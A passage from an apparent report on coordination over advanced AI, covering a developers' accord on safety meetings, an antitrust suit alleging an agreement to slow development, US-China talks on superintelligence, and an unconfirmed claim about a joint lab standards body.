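Developers have since made the most progress on the first step. On the second, the accord provides for regular meetings about safety standards, but no agreed limit on computing power, release dates or the pace of development is publicly known. In their antitrust lawsuit, the subscribers allege an agreement to slow down, but they have not yet proved it.

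Governments have taken first steps towards global cooperation. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks. But neither government signed the Paris call, so it creates no commitment between the two countries that matter most to the race.

A news aggregator has also carried an unconfirmed claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind formally launched a joint standards body. The joint safety work that Lehane acknowledged is more modest.
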